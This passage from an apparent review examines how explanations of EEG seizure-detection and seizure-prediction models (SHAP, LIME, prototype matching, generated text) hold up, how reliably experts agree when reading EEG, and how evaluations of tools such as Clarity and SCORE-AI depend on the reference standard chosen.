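- if *q* is above 0.5 and no higher than 0.8, *c* = *p* × *q*^1.5;
- if *q* is 0.5 or lower, *c* = *p* × *q*, with a ceiling of 0.3.

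With a probability of 0.95 and a quality of 0.7, confidence is 0.56. The system recommends immediate intervention at a confidence of 0.8 and an alert at 0.6, so here it recommends only further monitoring.

The quality score is the part of this output that a neurologist can verify, because loose electrodes and muscle activity are visible in the trace. The score also correlated fairly well (0.67) with an independent quality index. In Chen and colleagues' example, the quality stays near 0.5, so under their formula the confidence cannot rise much above 0.35, whatever the probability. They seem to have missed this, because they write that sustained predictions can still trigger an intervention. A reader could work out the limit from a display of all three curves, but not from one that showed only the final recommendation.

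### SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals

When a model is too complex to follow, developers often apply a separate method afterwards to estimate which inputs mattered. This estimate is called a post-hoc explanation. For EEG, the inputs are usually features that software calculates from each channel, such as theta power (4–8 Hz) or amplitude variability.

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It measures how much the output changes when a feature is added to those already known, and averages this change over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a detector's average output is 0.1. Knowing only the theta power raises it to 0.5, knowing only the amplitude raises it to 0.3, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. Theta adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.5. By the same calculation, amplitude gets 0.3. The two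 values add up to the full rise of 0.8.

If SHAP values show that theta power in the T7–P7 channel contributed most to the model's output, a neurologist knows which channel to check. The values do not show how the signal in that channel changes over time. A five-second average can be the same for a steady rhythm and for one that slows and spreads, and a reader needs to see that difference to identify an evolving seizure.

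LIME changes the input slightly many times, records how the output responds, and fits a simple formula that holds only near the original input. If the model works on features, the result is a list of conditions. *A deep hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-BiGRU architecture with explainability for mild cognitive impairment detection* gives conditions such as "T4_bin23 > 2.30", which refers to a band of frequencies at electrode T4 and can't be found in the waveforms by eye. If the model works on the raw signal, LIME can highlight points on the trace itself, as Pinto and colleagues did for one of their seizure predictors. A highlighted trace is much closer to what a neurologist reads, but the clinicians the team interviewed found no pattern in the marked segments.

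The two methods can also give different explanations of the same output. Rehman and Mun (2026), in *Explainable AI-Enhanced Ensemble Protocol*, applied both to a seizure detector. For one segment that the detector correctly gave a seizure probability of 98%, the methods' lists of ten features had only three in common. Across the models, the average overlap was 0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. Some disagreement is expected because a large slow wave raises theta power, amplitude and several related features together, and the methods can assign different weights to them.

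Rehman and Mun regard the lists as complementary, and both kinds often included theta power and amplitude over the temporal lobes, where many seizures arise. But a clinician who saw only one list for that segment would not know that seven of its ten entries were missing from the other method's list. The lists are useful for pointing clinicians to channels but much less useful for explaining why the alarm went off.

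A simpler method, occlusion, blanks out one channel at a time and measures how far the predicted probability falls. Chen and colleagues say each prediction will come with SHAP values, but their worked example uses occlusion. The two channels given the most weight are towards the back of the head, a pattern they call consistent with known pathways of seizure spread. This consistency makes the output plausible but doesn't confirm that the patient is about to have a seizure.

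A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. Pinto and colleagues searched for the smallest change in each feature that would reverse a prediction. A loan applicant can act on learning that a slightly higher income would have secured the loan, but a patient cannot decide to have less theta power. They therefore judged counterfactuals irrelevant to their predictors, but suggested that counterfactuals might help with forecasts that include things a patient controls, such as sleep and medication. A neurologist may also have no real trace to compare with the counterfactual, because changing one feature may imply an EEG that no brain could produce.

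### ProtoPMed-EEG: comparison with stored examples

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built the explanation into their model, ProtoPMed-EEG. The model sorts 50 seconds of EEG into six classes: seizure, lateralised periodic discharges, generalised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta activity, generalised rhythmic delta activity, and "other".

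1. A neural network converts each ten-second piece into 255 numbers, which gives 1,275 for the whole sample.
2. The model compares these numbers with those of 45 stored examples, or prototypes. Each prototype is a real EEG from the training data that received at least 20 expert votes. The model treats each set of numbers as a direction in space and measures the angle between the two. The similarity is 64 times the cosine of that angle, so it is 64 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.
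3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight that links the prototype to each class. Training starts with a weight of +1 for the prototype's own class and −1 for the others, and then adjusts them.
4. It adds up the contributions of all 45 prototypes and converts the six totals into probabilities.

With the starting weights, a similarity of 48 to a seizure prototype would add 48 to the seizure score and subtract 48 from each of the other scores. Thirty prototypes each represent a single class, with five per class. The other 15 represent pairs of classes, so that an EEG pattern intermediate between periodic discharges and a seizure can match an example that is also intermediate.

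The screen shows the new EEG at the bottom left, with ten seconds of waveforms, a ten-minute spectrogram, the model's probabilities and the votes of the experts who labelled it. Above it is a map on which each dot is an EEG and similar EEGs lie close together. On the right are three prototypes with their own waveforms, spectrograms and votes. Beside each prototype are its similarity to the new EEG, its weight for the predicted class, and the product of the two. The reader can ask for the three nearest prototypes, or for the nearest one from each of the three leading classes. The second is better for checking because it shows the rival interpretations side by side.

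This screen was built for exploring recordings that experts had already labelled. A new patient's EEG would have no expert votes. Participants in the user study used a simpler screen with one prototype and a bar chart.

### Whether a faithful explanation means a correct output

Barnett and colleagues argue that methods such as SHAP only approximate a model's calculation and often contradict one another, while their own explanation has "perfect fidelity" because the comparison with prototypes is itself the calculation. Rehman and Mun's mismatched lists support the point about contradiction. But the claim of perfect fidelity covers only the last steps of ProtoPMed-EEG. The network that produces the 1,275 numbers was originally part of SPaRCNet, the black-box model that Barnett and colleagues set out to improve on. They acknowledge that a clinician still has to guess how much wave amplitude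 or the distance between peaks contributed to the similarity.

The screen also shows only three of the 45 prototypes that contribute to the score and ten of the 50 seconds of waveforms that go into it. The map reduces 1,275 dimensions to two, so distances on it are only a rough guide. A reader could accept a good match on the screen without seeing what decided the score.

An explanation can faithfully reflect how a model reached its output even when the output is wrong. Barnett and colleagues checked the ten nearest neighbours of each test EEG. For generalised periodic discharges, 87% of the neighbours had the same majority label as the test EEG. For seizures, which were rare in the data, only 31% did. Explanations that show these neighbours are equally faithful for both patterns.

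Seizure prediction provides a starker case, in which a transparent model still performed poorly. One of the predictors that Pinto and colleagues tested was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of a few features whose weights anyone can read. It predicted 13% of seizures on average and did better than chance in five of 40 patients.

A faithful explanation can show a competent reader where to object. If ProtoPMed-EEG labels an EEG as a seizure by matching it to a prototype that plainly looks different, the reader has a good reason to reject the label. This requires the reader to be able to judge the resemblance, and a neurologist could not do that if a seizure predictor displayed preictal prototypes in the same way.

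### ProtoEEG-kNN and the quality of the match

Tang and colleagues designed ProtoEEG-kNN for the brief discharges between seizures. Instead of a small set of prototypes, it uses its entire training set of 12,411 one-second EEGs. It finds the ten most similar EEGs, all from other patients, and averages their labels. Each label is the fraction of eight specialists who saw a discharge, so the output reflects some of their uncertainty. For example, if all eight saw a discharge in six of the neighbours and two of the eight saw one in the other four, the output is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.7.

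Tang and colleagues added the range, variance and frequency content of each channel to the comparison so that the matches would look right to a neurologist. They also gave each channel a weight, which the display shows as bars beside the trace and as a map of the head. The reader can see whether the highest weights are on the electrodes where the discharge is.

Four neurologists and an EEG fellow then ranked four candidate matches for each of 100 clear discharges, without knowing how each candidate had been chosen. The match from ProtoEEG-kNN came first 47% of the time. An EEG picked at random from those with the same label came first 10% of the time, and the match from a more conventional prototype model only 5%. Yet the conventional model was almost as accurate as ProtoEEG-kNN, at 80% against 81%.

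This result complicates the case for built-in explanations. The conventional model's prototypes were part of its calculation and its labels were usually right, but experts found its examples less similar than randomly chosen ones. Even an accurate model with faithful explanations evidently may not give readers a comparison they can use, so developers have to test for that separately. Tang and colleagues tested this only on discharges that at least three-quarters of the specialists had recognised, although readers need the most help with ambiguous ones.

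### Descriptions in words

Some recent systems describe the EEG in sentences. *NeuroNarrator* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates a short text for each ten-second segment that covers any abnormal event, the region with the strongest activity, the main frequencies, and how these have changed since the preceding segments. The model receives at most three earlier segments, or 30 seconds, so it can describe a rhythm that is building up but not a change since the previous day.

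Unlike a prototype, a sentence of this kind is a further output of the model, and nothing guarantees that it reflects how the model arrived at a label. But a neurologist can check much of it directly. If the text mentions spike-and-wave complexes over the right frontotemporal region, the neurologist can look for them in those channels. For someone with the trace open, a statement they can check may be more useful than a faithful account of 1,275 numbers.

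The accuracy of such texts is harder to establish. NeuroNarrator learned from descriptions written by the language model GPT-4.1, not by neurologists. Software calculated the power in each frequency band at each electrode, and GPT-4.1 turned these figures and the existing dataset labels into prose. GPT-4.1 also graded the results. Human experts scored 1,500 of the texts, and their scores had a similar distribution, which is reassuring about the average but does not show that the experts and GPT-4.1 faulted the same texts. On a separate measure of factual agreement that runs from 0 to 1, NeuroNarrator scored 0.74 on a collection of normal and abnormal EEGs and 0.67 on one for epilepsy. Wang and colleagues seem generous in taking their scores as confirmation that the model keeps invented details to a minimum.

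In *CerebraGloss*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on images of EEG, using a waveform detector to generate the training material automatically. The model describes individual waveforms and answers follow-up questions, and it outperformed GPT-5 on a benchmark that its developers built. Asking which channels a description refers to would help a reader find the waveform in the trace. But the model generates that answer too, so the reader has to check it just like the original description.

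A plausible explanation can also misdescribe the EEG when the alarm is correct. *LLM-Powered Cross-Modal Alignment for Explainable Seizure Detection from EEG*, by Riazi, Shama and Venkataraman, describes SzXAI, a system that adds a text generator to existing seizure detectors. SzXAI predicts which of 20 concepts, such as "spike-and-wave" or "slowing", apply to a recording, and a language model then writes a summary. The precision of the concept predictions was 0.32, so about two in three of the predicted concepts were absent from the labels. The detectors performed well, and adding the text did not change them. A neurologist who finds a mistake in the summary has therefore learned little about whether the alarm was false, and still has to look for the seizure in the trace.

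## Agreement studies: how reliably experts read the same trace

A neurologist who checks an alarm against the raw EEG may reach a different conclusion from a colleague reading the same waveforms. How often they disagree depends on what the EEG contains and what they have to decide.

In *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns*, Jing, Ge and colleagues (2023) had 30 specialists from 18 institutions sort ten-second segments into seizure, the four main periodic and rhythmic patterns, or "other". The 50,697 segments came from 2,711 EEGs recorded at one Boston hospital. Two experts chose the same label 52% of the time, for a kappa of 0.42. An individual expert matched the group's consensus 65% of the time, for a kappa of 0.61.

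Jing and colleagues then asked whether the experts differed in skill or only in how readily they applied a label. For each expert, they plotted the share of true cases caught against the share of other segments wrongly included. Equally skilled readers who differ only in strictness fall along a single curve, because a more lenient reader catches more true cases but also overcalls more. One curve explained about 95% of the variation. Most disagreements therefore came from the experts' different thresholds for applying a label, so two neurologists can see the same features in a trace and still label it differently.

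Other studies report much better agreement. According to *Unveiling variability*, a systematic review of 275 studies, experienced readers of raw EEG reach kappas of 0.62 to 0.88 for detecting seizures. Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, found that technologists and neurophysiologists agreed on seizures and status epilepticus in 97% of 1,528 recordings. The recordings lasted 20 minutes and came from a varied group of patients, and readers can easily agree when a recording contains no seizure. Choosing among six labels for a pattern on the ictal-interictal-injury continuum is harder and closer to what a neurologist faces after an alarm in intensive care.

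Readers also disagree about measurements, which matters when 2.5 Hz separates a seizure from a pattern on the continuum. In *GROND*, Jing, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on frequency with an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement. Four experts who mostly counted waves by eye reached only 0.50 for lateralised periodic discharges. A partly different group of four, working on other recordings with interactive measuring tools, reached 0.90. But the 0.90 excludes segments that the group did not accept as examples of the pattern, and some raters were stricter about this than others. One rejected at most 13% of the segments for any pattern, while another rejected between 15% and 73%, depending on the pattern. For lateralised rhythmic delta activity, only 104 of 200 segments remained.

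The GROND software's estimates of the frequency of lateralised periodic discharges agreed with the experts' estimates slightly better than the experts' agreed with one another. When experts later reviewed cases where the software's estimate differed from the original label, they preferred the software's 94% of the time. An EEG reader whose count differs from that of such software should probably count again.

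### The same reader, twice

Experts do not always agree with their own earlier readings. In *Intra-rater Reliability in EEG Interpretation by Experts* (2025), Yuan, Katyal and colleagues gave 13 specialists the same 100 full-length EEGs twice, at least 60 days apart, without telling them that the recordings were the same. The specialists repeated their answer 96% of the time for generalised epileptiform abnormalities, 90% for focal ones, and 87–88% for abnormalities that were not epileptiform. Those who felt surest of recognising focal epileptiform abnormalities were, if anything, less consistent about them. None of the patients was critically ill, and intensive-care EEG may well be harder to read consistently.

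*Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts* (Yuan, Katyal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a checklist improves agreement, using nine experts and 200 possible discharges between seizures. In the second round, the experts had to mark which of six official criteria each waveform met, such as a sharp shape or a slow wave following it. Agreement barely changed (an AC1 of 0.48 before and 0.47 after), because the experts also disagreed about the individual criteria.

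The same data show that high agreement can be misleading. Half of the waveforms had labels from an earlier expert vote, and on those the experts' own first-round judgments had an agreement (AC1) of 0.34. Requiring a waveform to meet five of the six criteria to count as a discharge would have raised agreement to 0.60, but the group's majority would have caught 16% of the discharges instead of 82%. Requiring all six would have raised agreement to 0.87, but the majority would have caught none.

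### Status epilepticus by majority vote

For status epilepticus, a difference in labels can decide whether a patient gets urgent treatment. Alsherbini and colleagues examined this in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, published in August 2026. They used 604 recordings made with Ceribell's ten-electrode headband in three US hospital systems. Five specialists read all of them and two more read 382. Each worked alone, with the current definition of electrographic status epilepticus on the screen and no information about the patient.

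A majority of readers found status epilepticus in eight EEGs and seizures but not status epilepticus in 14. Another 40 had highly epileptiform patterns, 26 had other findings, 487 had no epileptiform abnormality, and 29 had no majority label. In four of the eight status cases, no more than 60% of the readers supported the diagnosis, so one changed vote would have ended the majority.

The comparison with Clarity, Ceribell's algorithm, counted an EEG as positive if the seizure burden reached 90% or the separate status monitor turned positive. Measured against the majority, the readers and Clarity scored as follows:

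| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| Reviewer 2 | 12.5% | 100% |
| Reviewer 3 (382 EEGs) | 40.0% | 98.9% |
| Reviewer 4 | 100% | 86.1% |
| Reviewer 5 | 75.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewer 6 | 87.5% | 98.3% |
| Reviewer 7 (382 EEGs) | 80.0% | 99.5% |
| Clarity | 87.5% | 93.9% |

Reviewer 2 accepted one of the eight cases and never overcalled. Reviewer 4 accepted all eight, along with about 83 EEGs that the majority rejected. Clarity lies between these two and is more lenient than most of the readers.

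These scores overstate the reviewers' accuracy, because each reviewer's own vote counted toward the majority decision used as the correct answer. When Alsherbini and colleagues left out the vote of the reader under test, the reviewers' median sensitivity fell to 60%, compared with 100% for Clarity. Their median specificity was 98.7%, compared with 93.5% for Clarity. But removing a vote also changes the standard, since a majority then requires three of four votes rather than three of five. Some of these comparisons also include only three status cases.

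Many studies use a smaller panel of three experts and accept the majority reading. Practical Neurology's *Rapid Response EEG Shows Class II Evidence for Reliably Detecting Status Epilepticus* (2025) describes a Yale evaluation of seizure-burden software that used this standard. Alsherbini and colleagues tried every panel of three among the five specialists who had read all the EEGs. Depending on the panel, the same 604 recordings contained four to 18 cases of status epilepticus, with a median of ten. Clarity flagged the same 43 EEGs in every comparison, so at most four of its alerts (9%) could be correct under the strictest panel and at most 18 (42%) under the most lenient. A difference in published precision between two products may therefore be due to the expert panels used.

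The Clarity figures are imprecise. The algorithm found seven of eight cases, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. *Accuracy of Seizure Burden Monitoring and Detection of Status Epilepticus* (Parvizi, Gupta and colleagues) lists at least four of its 15 authors as Ceribell employees, and the company owns the reviewers' readings. The study also tested version 7 of the algorithm, and Parvizi's team has since evaluated version 8 on 1,340 EEGs. These problems affect the finding about panels less, because it concerns only the human readers. That finding does depend on the eight-channel recording, which the reviewers could not rearrange into another montage.

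Withholding the history kept the comparison fair, because the software had no history either, but it made the readers' task artificial. Alsherbini and colleagues asked the reviewers whether they would treat each patient, and many hesitated to answer without knowing the history or earlier drugs. Knowing the history might make a reader quicker to diagnose status epilepticus in a patient who had just had a convulsion, and slower to diagnose it in other patients.

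### What 43 alerts are worth

A specificity of 93.9% sounds high, but status epilepticus was rare in this sample, and the two facts have to be combined:

- Of the 8 EEGs with status epilepticus, Clarity flagged 7 and missed 1.
- Of the 596 without it, Clarity flagged 36 and left 560 unflagged.

Seven of the 43 alerts were therefore correct, a precision of 16%. An alert raised the chance of status epilepticus from about one in 75 to about one in six, which justifies reading the trace but is weak grounds for treating the patient without doing so. If one patient in ten had status epilepticus, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 61%. A hospital that uses the headband only on patients with strong signs of status epilepticus will therefore get more reliable alerts than one that uses it widely.

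Small changes in specificity also matter a lot when a condition is rare. In a company poster, Ceribell (2025) reported results for the same version of Clarity on 1,148 EEGs, 21 of them with status epilepticus. Here, only a seizure burden of 90% or more counted as an alert, and 20 of the 51 alerts (39%) were correct. Specificity was 97% instead of 94%, which meant fewer than half as many false alerts per EEG. The patients and the expert labels also differed, so the simpler alert rule may not explain all of the improvement.

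Alsherbini and colleagues object to calling the other 36 alerts false. At least one reviewer saw epileptiform activity in all but two of them. A majority of reviewers found short seizures in three, highly epileptiform patterns in 17 and significant slowing in 13. (The paper reports 34 abnormal EEGs in total, one more than the sum of these.) The objection is fair for the 20 with seizures or highly epileptiform patterns, since a neurologist would want to know about them. It is weaker for slowing, which is common in very ill or sedated patients and is no reason by itself to give an antiseizure drug. Because the alert is for status epilepticus, a bedside doctor who accepts it could also escalate treatment for a patient with a much less urgent pattern.

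The absence of an alert was far more informative. Of the 561 EEGs that Clarity did not flag, one had status epilepticus. But the absence of an alert did not rule out other findings a neurologist looks for. In Ceribell's poster, 97 of the 778 EEGs with a seizure burden of zero throughout contained a seizure or a highly epileptiform pattern.

### SCORE-AI against experts and against recorded episodes

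When a panel's vote defines the correct answer, every disagreement between the software and the panel counts as the software's mistake. Researchers need evidence from outside the EEG under test to find out which was right.

Tveit, Aurlien and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Interpretation of Clinical Electroencephalograms Using Artificial Intelligence*, made both kinds of comparison with SCORE-AI, a model from Holberg EEG, which also makes autoSCORE. SCORE-AI judges whether a whole recording is normal and sorts abnormal ones into four classes: focal epileptiform, widespread epileptiform, focal non-epileptiform and widespread non-epileptiform. The team trained it on 30,493 EEGs annotated by 17 experts. On two test sets labelled by experts, one of 100 EEGs and one of 9,785, it performed about as well as the experts.

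For a third set of 60 EEGs, the reference was a video-EEG recording of the patient's usual attacks, which shows whether they are epileptic. According to NeurologyLive, SCORE-AI was right about epileptiform activity in 88.3% of these EEGs and the majority of three experts in 83.3%. That difference is too small to be conclusive. The experts had higher sensitivity (93.3% against 86.7%) but lower specificity (73.3%, against the 90% that Kahlon and colleagues give for SCORE-AI). These percentages fit a set with 30 patients in each group, in which the expert majority reported epileptiform activity in eight patients without epilepsy and the model reported it in three. If the expert vote had been the reference, the experts' eight false positives would have counted as correct.

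ISRCTN's *AI for epilepsy classification* (2024), the registered protocol for a later test in Montreal, also argues for an external standard, because no model can be shown to beat a panel whose readings define the correct answer. For normal and epileptiform EEGs, the Montreal team based the diagnosis on attacks recorded during a hospital stay. For the other abnormalities, which don't cause attacks, they used the medical chart. *Generalizability of electroencephalographic interpretation using artificial intelligence* (Mansilla, Tveit and colleagues, 2024) reports the test's results in 104 patients, where SCORE-AI was 92% accurate and the three experts were 94% accurate.

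That is strong evidence that SCORE-AI works on another hospital's patients and equipment, though the cases were more clear-cut than those in ordinary practice. Mansilla's team excluded patients with more than one kind of abnormality and those whose diagnosis remained unclear, and a neurologist chose 25-minute stretches that contained the main finding. SCORE-AI misclassified four of 14 EEGs with normal variants, which are harmless waveforms that can look abnormal, but only three of 38 without them. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but a real weakness could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Two members of the team work for Holberg EEG.

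In MDedge's *AI Matches Expert Interpretation of Routine EEGs*, the epileptologist Daniel Friedman points out that specialist centres make cleaner recordings than most of the world's EEG services. Wesley Kerr, an editor who handled the SCORE-AI paper, adds that the researchers tested the tool only by itself, although in practice a neurologist will work with it.

None of this supports using SCORE-AI as a seizure alarm. *AI and Neurology* notes that the developers did not train SCORE-AI to detect seizures or to read long intensive-care recordings. *From prehospital care to the emergency department* cautions that success on full-montage routine EEGs does not show how well the tool would work on emergency recordings with fewer electrodes.

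### What a disagreement tells the doctor

Alsherbini and colleagues suggest that an expert who disagrees with the software may be the one who differs from the majority. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. A typical reviewer has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98.7%. If that reviewer's errors were independent of Clarity's, the reviewer would reject about 38 of the 43 alerts, and about 7% of the rejected alerts would be real status epilepticus. The reviewer would accept about five, of which 90% would be real. Checking the trace therefore improves greatly on the alert alone, though the estimate is probably too optimistic because the patterns that mislead Clarity are likely to mislead reviewers as well.

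The value of a rejection depends heavily on who makes it. Reviewer 2 would reject nearly all the real alerts along with the false ones, so about 14% of the rejected alerts would still be real, barely below the 16% before review. On these figures, an alert rejected by Reviewer 4 would almost certainly be false. Few neurologists know how strict they are compared with their colleagues, because usually only one person reads each EEG.

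In the opposite case, the doctor sees status epilepticus but Clarity has raised no alert. The typical reviewer would make about eight such calls among the 561 unflagged EEGs, and most reviewers would agree with at most one of them. A doctor in this position has good reason to ask for a second reading, but waiting for the software to raise an alert would be unwise, because a missed case can cause lasting harm within an hour.

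Reports from hospitals fit this pattern. Alsherbini, Puranik and colleagues (2024), in *One-year Summary of Real-world Feedback Cases on Performance*, collected 233 EEGs that users had sent to Ceribell because they disagreed with Clarity. Users reported 75 possible missed seizures and 81 possible false alarms for status epilepticus. After an expert reviewed each EEG, the totals were 14 missed seizures and 71 false alarms. The clinicians were apparently better at recognising a false alarm than at finding a seizure that Clarity had missed. But Ceribell funded the work, and only one expert settled each case, using their own threshold for calling a pattern a seizure. The 233 cases were less than half a percent of the year's recordings, and nobody knows how many disagreements went unreported.

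### Cases a panel cannot settle

In *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025) compare several ways to handle split votes among experts in seizure detection in newborns. Requiring unanimity gives confident labels but discards every stretch of EEG on which the experts differ. A simple majority keeps those stretches but treats a vote of six to four the same as ten to none. In a joint review, the experts discuss their differences, but one or two forceful members can sway the others.

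Excluding ambiguous EEGs from a test can make software look more accurate than it will be in practice. *Expert-Level Detection of Epilepsy Markers in EEG on Short and Long Timescales*, by Li, Goldenholz and colleagues, tested a discharge detector on SCORE-AI's set of 100 EEGs. It counted an EEG as positive if at least 75% of the experts saw discharges and negative if none did, and excluded the 35 that fell in between. On the remaining 65, the detector ranked a positive EEG above a negative one 99.5% of the time. On a separate set of patients with newly diagnosed epilepsy, the figure was 88.8%. The two sets also differ in other ways, but doctors would most want help with the 35 EEGs excluded from the first.

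Kljajic and colleagues recommend a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. It measures agreement among the human readers, then again with the software in place of one of them. If the difference is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the software passes as another expert. A small sample makes the test easier to pass because the difference is estimated with more uncertainty. Software can also pass by sharing the experts' mistakes, including a habit of overcalling like the one in the 60-patient test of SCORE-AI.

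Video can settle some of these cases. In the checklist experiment by Yuan and colleagues, half of the 200 waveforms came from patients whose diagnosis was known because their attacks had been recorded on video-EEG. The experts agreed much better on these (an AC1 of 0.62, against 0.34 for the half labelled by vote). But they never saw the video, and the voted half deliberately included many borderline waveforms, so the difference is little evidence about the two standards. More usefully, the experiment showed that the majority missed about a fifth of the discharges in patients with proven epilepsy and overcalled none in the others. Video-EEG is still an indirect standard, because it establishes that the patient has epilepsy, and people with epilepsy can also have sharp waves with no diagnostic significance.

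Later evidence can help show whether a patient had status epilepticus. Alsherbini and colleagues accept that the real answer would require the patient's history and both earlier and later EEGs, none of which they had. A patient who wakes up as the pattern disappears after an antiseizure drug probably had status epilepticus, but one who stays unconscious may also have had it, because the drug sedates and the underlying brain injury remains.

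A fuller recording can serve as the reference for a sparser one and reveal seizures that the sparser one did not pick up. *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring* describes specialists reading four-sensor EEG from 20 patients, ten of whom the researchers already knew had had seizures during their stay in an epilepsy unit. Adding electrodes may improve agreement only slightly. In *Influences of electrode density on intracranial seizure localisation*, six epileptologists marked where seizures began on recordings from inside the skull, and a denser set of electrodes raised their average kappa from 0.45 to 0.49.

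For seizure prediction, a panel would have no agreed preictal pattern to vote on, so only the outcome can serve as the reference.

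## Interview studies: clinicians shown the EEG behind seizure predictions

A neurologist reviewing a seizure alarm knows roughly what a seizure looks like. Pinto and colleagues examined the harder case of prediction in a 2023 interview study. They built three seizure predictors, showed clinicians the EEG that one predictor had marked as preictal, and asked the clinicians to interpret it.

### Three predictors and 104 seizures

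The recordings came from 40 patients in Freiburg, Germany, whose temporal lobe epilepsy had not responded to drugs. Doctors were monitoring them to decide whether surgery could help. For each patient, Pinto and colleagues trained the models on the first three recorded seizures and tested them on the rest, 104 across all patients. The models classified five seconds of EEG at a time, and an alarm went off when Firing Power, a moving average of their outputs, reached 0.7. The team reserved ten minutes between an alarm and the seizure for the patient to act.

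The three models differed in how easily a person can follow their workings. The simplest was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of chosen EEG features. The second was a vote among 15 support vector machines (SVMs), each of which separates preictal from other EEG with a boundary. The third, and the hardest to follow, was a vote among three convolutional neural networks, which learn their own features from the cleaned signal. *Towards the Interpretation of Machine Learning Seizure Prediction Models* (Pinto, 2022), the doctoral thesis that contains the same study, lists results for each patient that add up to the seizure counts in this table.

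| Model | Mean sensitivity | Seizures predicted (of 104) | False alarms per hour | Patients above chance (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 13 | 0.40 | 5 |
| 15 SVMs | 0.17 | 16 | 0.87 | 7 |
| 3 neural networks | 0.04 | 4 | 0.18 | 3 |

For a warning device, Pinto cites targets of at least 90% sensitivity and at most 0.15 false alarms an hour. None of the three models comes close to meeting both. Some of the successes may be luck. If a useless model had a 5% chance of passing the test in each patient, it would pass in three or more of 40 patients about a third of the time, and in five or more about 5% of the time. Only the SVMs, which passed in seven patients, clearly did better than chance.

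Pinto and colleagues concede that this performance is far from good enough for clinical use. They still interviewed people about these weak models, and deliberately included patients in whom the models failed, because clinicians will want explanations most when a device is wrong. This is a fair way to study reactions to explanations but a poor way to find out whether the EEG changes visibly before a seizure, since a network that misses 100 of 104 seizures has probably not found the change, if there is one.

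### The interviews

The team first showed the explanations to ten data scientists and revised the material after their comments. It then showed the revised material to ten clinicians, all neurologists or EEG technicians at a centre for drug-resistant epilepsy. The interviews were informal and open-ended. The team analysed the transcripts with grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build themes from the material instead of testing a hypothesis. No participant had to accept or reject an alarm, so the study cannot show whether any explanation led to better decisions. The paper also does not report how many of the ten clinicians held each view.

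The team used LIME to highlight the points in the EEG that had pushed a neural network towards "preictal", and showed the marked traces only to the clinicians. The clinicians found no pattern in the highlighted points and, when asked specifically, no synchrony between parts of the brain. Pinto adds in the thesis that the highlights often covered some points but not similar ones seconds later.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the networks did not use a neurologist's reasoning. It is also possible that the networks had learned mostly noise, or that LIME misrepresented what they had learned. The difference doesn't matter to a clinician judging an alarm, who in each case can find nothing in the marked EEG to confirm or reject. But the finding doesn't rule out a visible preictal state that a better model might identify.

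The two professions also meant different things by "preictal". Clinicians often thought of a fast, spontaneous event starting some seconds before the seizure, whereas in the models it was a slow transition lasting 30 to 60 minutes. A clinician who is told that EEG is preictal may therefore look for a change on the wrong timescale. The professions also used "interictal" differently. According to the thesis, clinicians expect EEG with that label to contain abnormal discharges, while data scientists use it for everything between one seizure's aftermath and the next preictal period.

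This difference came out when the team displayed the curves of all 15 SVMs, which nearly coincided. The data scientists found the agreement reassuring. The clinicians were divided and tended not to answer, because they did not share the definitions behind the curves. Their caution was probably right, because 15 models trained on the same three seizures with the same labels can easily make the same mistake.

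Both groups found a plot of Firing Power over many hours the most intuitive. For patient 93402, it showed false alarms clustering after midnight, around noon and around 6 p.m. Both test seizures fell in or close to the first cluster. The team suggested that the clusters were periods when the brain was susceptible to seizures but didn't always have one. One clinician attributed the curve's rise from day to day to the tapering of the patient's medication. This is useful knowledge that a data scientist might not have, but it came from knowing how hospitals monitor patients and didn't require reading waveforms.

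Plots like this also make it easy to excuse errors. Patient 8902 had a seizure at 00:51, and the model's assumed preictal period began at 00:16. An alarm shortly after midnight therefore counted as false, although it came at most 51 minutes before the seizure. All the interviewees accepted the explanation that the brain's transition had begun early. They may have been right, and the patient would probably have been glad of the warning. But the same explanation could be given for any false alarm followed by a seizure.

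The team then inspected the plots of all 40 patients. In 14, the model had missed at least one seizure but its curve still looked trustworthy to them. In 21, the curve was poor but the patient had fallen asleep or woken up during the preictal period. Pinto and colleagues report both counts as statistically significant. For this calculation, they assumed that such a coincidence would occur by chance in 5% of seizures, a figure they chose because the real one was unknown. It could well be too low for a change between sleep and waking during a period of half an hour or more. The people judging the curves also already knew when the seizures had occurred.

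No clinician objected that the SVMs or the neural networks were opaque. Pinto and colleagues infer that transparency matters less for seizure prediction than many researchers believe, and suggest that this may be because nobody knows what the EEG should look like before a seizure. If so, the clinicians lacked the knowledge to check even a transparent model, so their silence doesn't show that they endorsed opaque ones.

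### Patient 8902

The logistic regression predicted both of patient 8902's test seizures, with 0.11 false alarms an hour. Five of its seven features involved gamma activity (above 30 Hz), which made the clinicians suspicious because scalp electrodes capture the brain's gamma rhythms poorly, while muscles produce plenty of activity at those frequencies. One clinician said, "until proven otherwise, everything is an artefact." Pinto and colleagues had already warned, in their earlier study of an evolutionary algorithm for choosing features, that gamma power from the scalp probably contains muscle activity.

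The interviews produced two hypotheses about the gamma features. They might reflect real fast activity in the brain, which the team could not test without electrodes inside the skull. Or they might come from the patient's muscles jerking before a seizure, in which case the model was predicting seizures from movement. Video would have helped settle this, but the team had none.

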